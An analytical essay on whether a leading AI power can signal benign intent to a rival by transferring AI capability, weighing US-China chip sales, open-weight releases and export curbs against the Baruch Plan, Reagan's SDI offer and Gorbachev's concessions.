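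Advocates of strategic benefit-sharing usually ask for less. They would offer other states money, medical technology or monitored access to older models in exchange for commitments, such as ending their riskiest AI projects. Such a trade may benefit both sides, but most versions would deliberately preserve the American lead, so a hegemony-seeking leader could make the same offer and keep its chance of dominance. Some advocates would also share power, for instance by handing over the weights of leading models or giving other states a veto over their use. Those offers could reveal the leader's aims, but a benign leader would also give up far more by making them.

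RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues for contact without the spread of technology. Its main reason is that much safety research also makes AI more capable:

- Developers can use human feedback to train a model to respect freedom and equality, or to follow Communist Party ideology.
- A test of whether a model can assist in cyberattacks can also help to train it for them.
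- Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

A safer system may also be more dangerous in a rival's hands, because the rival's armed forces will trust it with more. RAND therefore prefers to discuss risk management, incident reporting and which abilities should count as red lines. The United States could also learn from these discussions, since all of China's AI regulations in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same safety techniques eventually, but thinks even a few months' lead could matter.

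Talks of this kind keep s very low and leave p1 unchanged, so either type of leader would agree to them. They could still help prepare for a transfer. RAND expects regular contact between specialists to build some trust and improve each side's knowledge of the other. This would reduce the leader's doubts about the receiver, which are the largest part of s.

Brundage and Werner propose a middle course, in which the United States continues to compete but assures Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise the Communist Party's rule, shares some safety lessons, and pays to repair flaws in open-source software on a large scale. A benign leader gives up unusually little by making these repairs, because they protect American networks too. A hegemony-seeking leader would lose flaws it might have used in an attack, and could not easily restore them in systems that others had repaired. But it could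 keep its most valuable discoveries secret, so the repairs alone would probably not lower p1 enough to reveal its aims.

The American and Chinese governments are closest to RAND's approach. In mid-September 2026, Elon Musk called for the two countries' AI laboratories to cooperate, but Ruberry (2026), in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, reported that experts thought a sweeping deal unlikely at the coming summit. At the summit, the governments agreed to hold talks, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue." It said the two sides would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

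Much of the disagreement between Goldstein and Salib and RAND concerns what would happen without a transfer. RAND concentrates on what the United States would lose by strengthening China, while Goldstein and Salib think a country that falls behind may attack before its rival's lead becomes permanent. If a benign leader would lose 10 from opposition and 12 from a transfer, it should follow RAND's advice. If refusing would lead to a war in which it lost 60, it should share. But in the earlier example of such a war, which left the leader only a 5% chance of dominance, a hegemony-seeking leader would get −55 by refusing and 8 by making the transfer. It would therefore share too, and China would learn nothing about American intentions.

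## Why a rival may misread a genuine transfer

A benign leader could fail to reassure its rival even by making a transfer that every hegemony-seeking leader would refuse to make. The rival sees what the leader hands over but has to guess why. Most of the AI capability that passed between the United States and China in 2025 and 2026 was sold or publicly released, which brings the sender money, users or influence. Both types of leader may want those things, whatever they plan to do with a decisive advantage.

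### One act, several motives

The last barrier to reassurance that Yoder describes is uncertainty about motives. A state has goals on many issues, and its rival cares much more about some issues than others. To interpret an act, the rival needs to know both what the state wants on the issues the rival cares about and whether those issues motivated the act. Yoder compares this to an equation with two unknowns.

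His main example is China's push for control of the South China Sea. China might want the natural resources there, or territory that it sees as part of its national identity. Or it might want more military power in the region or control over shipping, which the United States would mind much more. All four motives would produce similar behaviour, and a state with hostile aims will claim whichever one worries its rival least. Nazi Germany did this in the 1930s, when it told the Allies that it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans.

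States that bargain openly have less reason to hide their priorities, because they want concessions on the issues they value most. In the 1960s, for instance, the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

Friendly acts can be ambiguous in the same way. Kydd suggested that two states might build trust through a trade treaty and then move on to a security treaty. Yoder objects that their aims may be compatible on trade but incompatible on security. He does not discuss AI, but his objection extends to a leader that sells AI capability, since the sale may show only that the leader wants the money.

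Suppose the transfer in the base case also earns the sender 6 units. A hegemony-seeking leader then gets 20 − 4 + 6 = 22 by transferring and 20 by refusing, so it makes the transfer, as a benign leader does. Any return above 4 units has this effect. The rival may not know how large the return is. If it initially sees a 40% chance that the leader seeks hegemony, and thinks that four in five hegemony-seeking leaders would earn enough to make the transfer worthwhile, seeing the transfer lowers its estimate only to 35%.

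### Chip sales

The Trump administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Explaining the reversal on CNBC, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology and was not selling them its best chips.

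If such a policy works, selling chips increases the leader's power. Chinese chipmakers lose customers, and the leader can later threaten to cut off a rival that depends on it. The sale might then give the leader a better chance of dominance than selling nothing would, making p1 higher than p0. A hegemony-seeking leader would have more reason than a benign one to make such a sale. Beijing had a related suspicion about the H20, and its internet regulator summoned Nvidia within weeks to ask whether the chips contained back doors.

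The administration later allowed sales of a stronger chip, the H200. Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). American hawks were furious because they wanted to deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, negotiated the arrangement with Trump and argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

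From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million companies had asked to ship. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of firms it says have Chinese military backing.

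Approvals are a poor measure of what China received, though a government that licenses sales to companies on such a list might seem relaxed about China's military strength. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Kessler had reason to play down the sales to Congress. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, he had also pressed his staff to approve them faster.

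In its third quarter, Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper line, which includes the H200. It stopped in November, although it still had the US government's approval (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

Chinese officials and commentators did not treat the sales as a sign of goodwill. In March 2026, when Washington was considering a cap on H200 sales, a Chinese expert took the idea as a sign of American anxiety about weak chip sales. An analyst said Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional" for China. Both comments appeared in the state-run Global Times, which links to them from *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). Pride or bargaining may explain some of this, but a buyer that regards the chips as optional has no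 reason to think the seller made a sacrifice.

A hegemony-seeking leader could well have made the same sales while keeping its newest chips, collecting the tariff and hoping to slow the growth of China's own chip industry. The hawks' anger is some evidence that the United States was not seeking hegemony, since people who wanted to preserve the American lead thought the sales would shrink it. But Huang also claimed to be serving American interests. When a country's own experts disagree about whether a sale strengthens or weakens it, a rival cannot infer much about the government's aims from its decision to sell.

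### Open-weight releases

An open-weight release gives everyone, including the rival, a model that the sender cannot take back. It looks generous but may add little to the rival's capability. The best American models remain closed, and the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trails them by more than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro does. A Chinese laboratory that downloaded Ergo would therefore gain little that it could not get from a Chinese competitor, and the leader's chance of dominance would hardly change.

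Companies give commercial reasons for these releases. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Meta could release the weights of its Llama models without losing revenue because it did not make its money by selling access to AI models. He also wrote that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. A year later, he wrote that as models approached superintelligence, Meta would have to be careful about which ones it released. A company can thus release only the models that matter least for dominance.

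The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to release open models, partly because these could become global standards in business and research. A Chinese official who read the plan could reasonably conclude that an American release was a bid for influence.

American officials can be just as suspicious of Chinese models, as the House Homeland Security Committee's complaint about extracted capabilities shows. But commercial motives would also explain why Chinese companies release weights. A company whose models are slightly behind may struggle to sell access to them but can win users by giving them away.

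China would learn more about American intentions from a release if it included America's strongest model while that model was still well ahead. Even then, the company might be trying to ruin a competitor that charged for access. Releasing the weights to everyone would also make them available to terrorists, so a benign government might prefer to give them to China privately.

### Limits on access

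Refusals are ambiguous too. In September 2025, Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world from using its models. It argued that Chinese law could force them to share data with the intelligence services, and that they might use its models to improve their own. A benign leader could withhold AI for these reasons, but a hegemony-seeking leader would want the same restriction. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is even harder to read as a message to China, because it also applied to citizens of allied countries.

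The Commerce Department's new rule of November 2026 was aimed more directly at China. Its title refers to "remote access to American super intelligence technology". According to *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (蔺, 2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the department now requires licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil because it saw a high risk that chips would reach China illegally through those countries.

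China's foreign ministry called the US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors economic coercion. The commerce ministry said the United States was stretching the idea of national security, abusing export controls and departing from what Trump and Xi had agreed (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). It also threatened countermeasures. The warning came days before the two presidents were due to meet (Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026)), so China may have complained partly to improve its bargaining position.

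The rule gives China only weak reason to suspect American aims, because a benign government that doubted China's intentions would also want to stop smuggling. A hegemony-seeking government could therefore introduce the rule without revealing its aims.

### Who is the sender?

In the signalling models, a state decides what to send. In AI, a company often decides, and the government only permits or forbids the transfer. An export licence shows that officials were willing to tolerate a sale, but not that they wanted China to be stronger or would have given up anything to make it so.

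Nvidia withdrew from China in November 2026, ending sales that the US government had approved. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the decision the day after the Commerce Department issued its rule. The chair of Nvidia's board said that national security was changing the company's market. Beijing could have interpreted the withdrawal as a company protecting itself from political trouble or as the result of private government pressure. Asked about the decision, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said only that China had already stated its position on American chip exports many times (Yicai's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026)).

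The American government is not always united either. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under export control law to make the figures on chip approvals public, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). A rival reading the administration's approvals as a signal would also have to consider that Congress might force the administration to stop them.

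Some American capability reaches China without the United States deciding to transfer it. In November 2026, reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about claims that Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought H200 chips despite export controls. If the claims are true, the chips strengthened China but gave it no evidence about American intentions.

Chinese observers may not distinguish American companies from their government. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers "consistently drew connections" between Google DeepMind's abilities and American state power. The researchers treated private companies' capabilities as an extension of the state's. AlphaGo, the system that attracted their attention, came from a London-based laboratory owned by an American company.

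This evidence concerns capabilities and does not show how the same researchers would interpret a gift or a sale. If they saw companies as arms of the state there too, they might wrongly credit Washington with restraint because a company gave away a model to gain users, or wrongly blame it for hostility because a company left the Chinese market to avoid a scandal. They have some grounds for linking companies to the state, since the Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million.

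A government can make its role clearer by paying for a transfer. If the United States bought the right to share a company's model, gave the weights to China and announced that the president had made the decision, China would have less reason to attribute the gift to the company's sales strategy. The government would also bear a cost it could have avoided by doing nothing.

### What experiments show about believing assurances

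Even when the sender is clear, observers judge the same assurance differently depending on how strong the sender is and how it has behaved before. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested both influences in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, using a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Participants read about an imaginary 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader said he wanted peaceful relations but threatened action if the United States refused.

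Cebul and his colleagues varied two details at random. Some participants read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Everyone then estimated how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused the demand, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave in. The first estimate measures belief in the threat and the second belief in the assurance.

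The table shows the average change each detail produced, unadjusted for participants' backgrounds. The first two columns use five-point scales, and the last uses a four-point scale.

| What participants read | Belief in China's assurance | Belief in China's threat | Willingness to resist the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is militarily superior | −0.18 | +0.40 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier agreement | +0.34 | No clear effect | −0.29 |

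Greater power made China's assurance less believable, but a record of restraint made it more believable, and the record had the larger effect. When Cebul and his colleagues estimated both effects together and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, a superior China that had kept its agreement was still slightly more believable than a weaker one that had not. A powerful state can therefore offset some of the distrust its power creates by keeping its agreements.

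Participants were less willing to resist a stronger China even though they trusted it less, because its power made the threat more believable. Similarly, a rival may stop opposing an AI leader out of fear, so the leader should not assume that a transfer has reassured it.

The effects were small compared with the differences between individual participants, and China's record explained only about 2% of the variation in how much they believed its assurance. Participants were also judging a promise that came with a threat, which an AI transfer need not involve. China had at most regional superiority in the scenario. A leader close to a decisive advantage would be far more powerful, and we cannot tell from the experiment whether a good record would still compensate for that much power.

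On this evidence, China would look at what the United States had done after earlier promises. Cebul and colleagues mention two episodes that would count against Washington. In 2003 the Libyan leader Muammar al-Gadhafi obtained assurances that the United States would not press for regime change, and then dismantled his nuclear programme. The United States intervened against him in 2011. During the Korean War, the American advance across the 38th parallel in October 1950 convinced Mao that the United States was aggressive, and he dismissed its later promises of restraint.

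A receiver's existing attitudes can matter as much as the sender's record. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) used two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to test which members of the American public would find costly signals of reassurance persuasive. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals pushed opinion further apart. Kertzer and his colleagues call this motivated scepticism, meaning that people accept evidence that fits their general beliefs and dismiss evidence that does not.

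If Chinese officials reacted in the same way, an American transfer would persuade those who already thought cooperation was possible, but not the hardliners. The United States would then have to know who made the decisions in Beijing as well as what the transfer was worth. Yoder and Haynes's laboratory subjects also responded too little to good evidence, although they were strangers playing for small sums, with no political loyalties at stake.

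Officials may have more experience than the public in judging foreign governments, but they usually decide in groups, which could make them slower to change their minds. In a large experiment that Kertzer describes, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's willingness to fight than individuals did, and they revised it less when they received new information. If this result about resolve also holds for reassurance, a government that first believes a leader is hostile may be harder to persuade otherwise than any of its members would be alone.

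### Making the motive legible

A leader can choose a transfer that is hard to explain except as restraint. It would earn the leader little money, go specifically to the rival, and provide a capability that matters for dominance.

A benign leader that needs compensation can accept some, provided that the transfer is large and the rival can see roughly what the leader is earning from it. In the base case, the return can be as high as 4 without changing a hegemony-seeking leader's choice. If the transfer cut that leader's chance of dominance to 10% at the same cost, the return could be as high as 14. A published price would help the rival judge the return, while a secret side deal would make it wonder what else the leader had received.

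If the leader transfers capability specifically to its rival, the rival can rule out the explanation that the leader was looking for customers around the world. Such a transfer is also politically harder for the leader, because its allies and voters will ask why an adversary received something they did not. But it can still be an attempt to make the rival dependent. Weights that the rival can run on its own chips raise less suspicion of this than hosted access or chips that need American software.

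How strongly a transfer signals restraint depends mostly on its contents. Suppose American AI systems had found serious flaws in the networks that China uses to control its nuclear forces, and the United States told China how to repair them. This would be much better evidence of restraint than a shipment of last year's chips, because the information has no market, is useful mainly to China, and is something a leader planning a disarming strike would badly want to keep secret. But even a benign leader would have to reveal some of its spying to share it, and China could not be sure that the United States had disclosed every flaw.

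Even a transfer like this leaves one hostile explanation, which is that the leader wants to buy time. To rule it out, the rival has to reconsider how much the transfer lowers the leader's chance of dominance and whether the leader could later regain that chance.

### Whether weak signals add up

A leader that cannot make one convincing transfer might make many modest ones. Each would be weak evidence of benign intent, but enough of them can be persuasive, though only if the transfers have different innocent or selfish explanations.

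Suppose a benign leader would always agree to a certain chip sale, while a hegemony-seeking leader would agree only if it had a commercial motive, which three quarters of them do. A rival that starts with a 40% suspicion should lower it to 33% after one sale. What it should conclude from further friendly acts depends on whether the same motive lies behind all of them:

| Friendly acts seen | Suspicion if each act has a separate motive | Suspicion if one motive explains them all |
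|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 27% | 33% |
| 3 | 22% | 33% |
| 4 | 17% | 33% |

A leader that sells chips for profit will sell them again next year, so a second sale gives the rival no further evidence that the leader is benign. A chip sale, a free repair of Chinese software and an invitation to inspect data centres would be more convincing together, because no single commercial motive explains all of them. But a patient hegemony-seeking leader might do all three to look harmless until it is strong enough. It has no reason to stop making small friendly gestures until together they greatly reduce its chance of dominance, and by then they amount to a large transfer.

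Unfriendly acts add up as well, and American policy in 2025 and 2026 included both friendly and unfriendly ones. Suppose the rival sees three friendly acts with separate motives and two unfriendly ones, and each unfriendly act should raise suspicion as much as a friendly one lowers it. An impartial official in Beijing would lower their suspicion from 40% to 33%. A sceptical official who gives friendly acts only half the weight they deserve, but unfriendly ones their full weight, would raise theirs from 40% to 43%.

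## Past offers to share a decisive technology

No leading state has yet given a rival its best AI model to prove its good intentions, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear weapons. The United States offered to share atomic energy with the Soviet Union in 1946 and missile defences in 1986, and during the Cold War it helped the Soviets to lock their warheads against unauthorised use. How much these offers could reveal about American intentions depended on when the United States would deliver, whether it could back out, and whether an American government bent on domination would have offered the same. Historians have no such government to observe, so they can only infer the answer to the last question from what it would have lost by making the offers.

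### Atomic energy, 1945 and 1946

Five weeks after Hiroshima, Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, urged President Truman to approach Moscow. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) warned that the Soviet Union would start a secret arms race "of a rather desperate character" if the United States and Britain kept the bomb to themselves. He proposed that all three countries stop making and improving bombs. The United States would store its existing bombs, and nobody would use one unless all three governments agreed. They might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy.

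Stimson knew the offer was a gamble and accepted that it might bring the Soviet bomb forward a little. But he expected the Soviets to master production of the bomb within four to twenty years anyway, and he cared more about whether they would be willing partners by then. He believed that the only way to make a man trustworthy is to trust him, so he hoped the offer would change Soviet aims. He wrote much less about what it would prove about American aims.

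Signing the agreement would probably have proved little about American intentions. The Soviets, who had no bombs, would have promised not to build any, while the United States kept its bombs on its own soil and its factories intact. A hegemony-seeking government could have signed, enjoyed some years without Soviet competition and then broken the agreement.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which draws lessons for AI governance from this period, describes a bolder proposal that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr made in 1944. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiating while the weapon was still under development. That would have been better evidence of benign aims, because a government planning to dominate would have had strong reason to keep the project secret. But Soviet spies had already penetrated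 the project, so the Soviet government would have learned less from the disclosure than American officials supposed.

The American offer took shape in March 1946, in a report for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write, expressed doubt that inspections alone could stop a state from building bombs. It proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own all the raw materials for nuclear fuel and run every dangerous plant. States could keep their peaceful research and power stations. The United States would hand over its bombs and facilities in phases, but would continue its own atomic work until the Authority existed.

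Under this plan, the Authority would spread its plants among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be far ahead if the system collapsed. The United States could not have taken back a plant on Soviet soil without force, just as it could not take back AI chips in China. A government that hoped to dominate the Soviet Union would have fought to keep this provision out, so Moscow could have treated it as considerable evidence that the United States did not seek domination.

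Another part rested on a technical mistake. The Authority would supply states with "denatured" fuel, which was meant to work in power stations but not in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that no such fuel is possible, though people at the time believed it was. A leader that hands over an AI model after removing its dangerous skills might make the same kind of mistake.

### Who would go first

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan at the United Nations in June 1946, toughened it by demanding "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council. According to OSTI's *international control*, an official American history, the Acheson-Lilienthal report had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

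The order of steps did more to weaken the offer as a signal. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources first, which would have exposed Soviet secrets before the United States gave up any of its own. The United States would surrender its stockpile only once the Authority could stop others from building bombs, as Williams (2005) explains in a history for the Carnegie Endowment. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could abandon the process partway and lose very little.

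A hegemony-seeking American government could therefore have made the same proposal. It would have learned where the Soviets mined and processed uranium, which is useful for planning an attack, and could then have cited some Soviet breach as a reason to stop. In the base case, a hegemony-seeking leader that imitates a benign one keeps its 50% chance of dominance and gets a payoff close to 50, compared with 20 if it offers nothing.

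But a benign government also had good reason to insist on this order. If it had scrapped its bombs first and the Soviets had cheated, it would have lost its main counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe. Both a benign and a hegemony-seeking government would have wanted the survey first, so Moscow could not tell from this demand which type it faced.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each would punish violators under its own laws. Only the United States had any weapons to destroy, so a hostile Soviet government could have signed as readily as a friendly one. The Soviets also insisted on keeping their veto, which became the focus of Baruch's opposition. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless, because the only real sanction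 against a great power was the threat of war.

Stalin's government saw the Baruch Plan as an American attempt to stay ahead. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, describes an October 1946 speech in which his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to maintain the American monopoly. In December the UN's atomic commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, near the early end of Stimson's range.

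A more generous offer might have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, before Stimson wrote his memorandum. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and thought Stalin understood that Truman would not give up American weapons either. Reassurance can work only if the receiver is uncertain about the sender, and Stalin may already have made up his mind about the United States.

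American motives also shifted during the negotiations. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, accepted international control after he found that the bomb was not helping him bargain with the Soviets. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost any hope it had for the plan and was negotiating only for propaganda. They conclude that radical schemes to control a dangerous technology can win broad support, though that support may be tenuous and cynical. A rival weighing an offer to share AI would have to judge which of the offer's supporters would still be in power when the technology was due to be shared.

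Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail. Its failure is therefore poor evidence that sharing cannot reassure a rival. The United States never proposed to give up anything important before the Soviets did, so nobody found out how Stalin would have responded to such an offer.

### Reagan's promise to share missile defence

Ronald Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on ways to shoot down ballistic missiles, in 1983. Soviet leaders feared that the United States might strike first and then use such a shield to stop the Soviet missiles that survived. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan offered Mikhail Gorbachev a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defence once it worked, as part of a deal under which both countries would eliminate their ballistic missiles.

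Reagan cited the postwar atomic offer as evidence of American restraint. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the afternoon of 11 October records him recalling that the United States alone had nuclear weapons after the war and offered to place them under international control. "We could have dictated to the whole world, but we didn't," he told Gorbachev. The example was unpersuasive because Moscow had taken the offer for a trick. The United States also had fewer than twenty bombs as late as 1947, perhaps too few to dictate to other countries.

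Gorbachev replied that he was sorry, but he could not take Reagan seriously on sharing. He said the United States would not give the Soviets oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", so handing over high technology would be "a second American Revolution", which was not going to happen. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), a guide to the American and Soviet documents, has "milking machines" instead of "milk factories". Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not get its benefits. Gorbachev answered that he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

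This was a reasonable way to judge the offer, because a country that restricted exports of dairy equipment was unlikely to give away its most advanced military technology, whatever its president wanted. An American promise to share future AI models with China would invite a similar reply as long as Washington requires licences to ship chips to Malaysia.

The next morning Reagan made another argument, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for 12 October. He said the United States would share its research "out of our own self-interest", because a defence that everyone had would threaten nobody. This would be a good reason for a benign power to share, but a hegemony-seeking power would want the shield because its rival lacked one. Gorbachev could accept the argument only if he already believed that Reagan and his successors did not want to dominate.

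Reagan's promise could not separate a benign power from a hegemony-seeking one because the United States had no working defence to hand over. A hegemony-seeking president could have made the same promise, built the defence without interference and decided later whether to share it. Reagan would also leave office in January 1989, so a successor would have had to keep the promise. A treaty would have helped only a little because a state can withdraw from one, as both leaders knew. They spent much of the summit arguing about how long they would promise not to withdraw from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences.

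Reagan's proposal to eliminate ballistic missiles was worth more to the Soviets than his promise to share the missile shield. Without those missiles, the United States would have found a surprise first strike much harder, whatever its aims. But the Soviets would have had to make deep cuts while American work on the shield continued. The last American formula, recorded in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), would have kept both countries in the ABM Treaty for ten years while they continued whatever research, development and testing it permitted. Gorbachev wanted to confine the work to laboratories, and the summit ended without an agreement. One of his advisers, Georgy Arbatov, had told the American negotiators during the night that their position required "an exceptional level of trust", which meant the offer could do little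 to build trust between the two sides.

Savranskaya and Blanton, who think the offer was apparently sincere, ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted it. The United States would have come under pressure to deliver despite fierce opposition from its military and foreign-policy establishment. Gorbachev could then have asked for some early research results, and he would have learned more from the response than from the promise. A refusal would still have been ambiguous, because a benign government might fear that the results would show Soviet engineers how to defeat the shield.

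By the end of October Gorbachev was willing to allow SDI tests in the air and on the ground, though not in space. Reagan's offer to share does not seem to have been the reason. Soviet scientists had already told Gorbachev that decoys and extra warheads could defeat a shield cheaply, and he had said at Reykjavik that SDI did not worry him militarily. He became more flexible because he doubted the technology, not because he trusted the United States with it.

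### Locks for Soviet warheads

The United States did help the Soviet Union with permissive action links, devices that keep a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. This makes it harder for a rogue officer or a thief to set off a bomb. Unlike missile defence, the technology already existed, and the United States could not take back what Soviet engineers had learned about it.

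The help was still very weak evidence of American ambitions. An unauthorised Soviet launch might have destroyed American cities, so any American government, however aggressive, had reason to prevent one. The locks also did not help the Soviets resist American power. Suppose sharing them was worth 2 units to the United States and left its chance of dominance at 50%. A hegemony-seeking leader would then get 52 by sharing and 20 by refusing.

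RAND takes this case as a model for AI, since the United States may again want its competitors to be safer out of self-interest. It also credits earlier contact between specialists with making the cooperation possible. RAND is wary of technical cooperation with China because safety research overlaps with capability research. That overlap would also make sharing AI safety methods slightly more informative about a leading power's intentions than sharing the locks was. If a safety method also made Chinese models much stronger, a hegemony-seeking leader would hesitate to share it.

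### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd's main example of reassurance that worked involves no transfer of technology. Between 1987 and 1989 Gorbachev gave up weapons, troops and territory, and Kydd argues that this convinced Western leaders because an expansionist Soviet Union would not have done it. The concessions varied a good deal in how much they took away and how easily Moscow could have reversed them:

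| Concession | How Moscow could have reversed it | What a hostile Soviet leader would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Removing medium-range missiles from Europe (offered at Reykjavik, 1986) | By moving them back from Asia | Very little |
| Destroying these missiles everywhere (treaty signed in 1987) | By building new ones | One class of weapon out of several |
| Leaving Afghanistan (completed in February 1989) | By invading again | A foothold, but also a costly war |
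| Cutting 500,000 troops and pulling tank divisions out of eastern Europe (announced in December 1988) | By recruiting and redeploying, over months or years | Much of its ability to attack western Europe by surprise |
| Letting eastern Europe's communist governments fall (1989) | By invading several countries | Control of half the continent |

American officials distinguished reversible concessions from lasting ones. When Gorbachev offered at Reykjavik to remove the missiles from Europe, Richard Perle of the Pentagon pointed out that the Soviets could move them to Asia and bring them back whenever they wished. The 1987 treaty met that objection by requiring both sides to destroy the missiles. The Soviets destroyed about twice as many as the United States did.

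A rival explanation is that Gorbachev cut his forces because the Soviet economy was declining and he could no longer afford them, in which case a hostile leader with the same budget would have cut them too. Gorbachev did complain about money. When Reagan raised Soviet failures to buy American wheat, he replied that oil prices had fallen and the money for the wheat had stayed in America and Saudi Arabia. *Memorandum of Conversation*, by Ledsky and Simons, records him telling Reagan in New York in December 1988 that the two countries could help each other with their budget deficits by working together.

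The money a concession saves weakens it as a signal, just as profit weakens the signal from a chip sale. In the base case, a hegemony-seeking leader will make the transfer if it gains more than 4 units in return. The withdrawal from Afghanistan saved a great deal of money and ended Soviet involvement in a war the Soviets were not winning, so a hegemony-seeking leader might well have withdrawn too. Some of the troop cuts are open to the same doubt, because a government that wanted to rebuild its economy and resume the contest later would have started by cutting forces it could spare.

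The economic explanation is weaker for 1989. The Soviet Union still had several hundred thousand soldiers in eastern Europe and had crushed revolts there in 1956 and 1968. No Western government was likely to fight to stop it from doing so again. A leader who valued domination could have kept much of the region by force, though this would have meant losing Western credit and goodwill. Economic trouble made that loss harder to bear, so it probably explains part of the decision not to use force, but the Soviet leaders of 1956 and 1968 would hardly have given up the region to save money. The economic and signalling accounts are compatible, since a poor country has more reason to seek its rivals' trust.

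A country leading in AI could not simply copy Gorbachev. He led a declining power with little prospect of dominating the United States, whereas the AI leader would be giving up an advantage it expected to grow. His example may also discourage others, because the Soviet Union lost its alliance and had dissolved by the end of 1991. His concessions did not cause all of this, but a benign government that studied the case might conclude that convincing a rival can require a far greater sacrifice than the 4 units in the base case.

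### How AI differs

Sharing atomic energy meant moving materials and building plants over several years, which gave Baruch a reason to proceed in stages. An AI leader could send a copy of a finished model in a day and keep the original. It could therefore go first, which neither side would do in 1946, and would not have to ask for trust in a future delivery, as Reagan did. But because models are so easy to copy, the leader could not delete one to send the kind of signal that Gorbachev sent by destroying missiles. Inspectors could watch workers cut up a missile, but a government that deleted a model in front of them might have another copy elsewhere. Only the destruction of chips and data centres could be verified as it was for missiles.

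AI models also become obsolete much faster than nuclear bombs. A bomb of 1945 design could still destroy a city decades later. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons gain little further strategic value once a state can reliably retaliate after an attack, and they see no obvious plateau of this kind in AI. If the United States had helped the Soviets gain the ability to retaliate reliably, it would have permanently lowered its chance of dominating them. A single AI model would seldom give a rival such lasting security.

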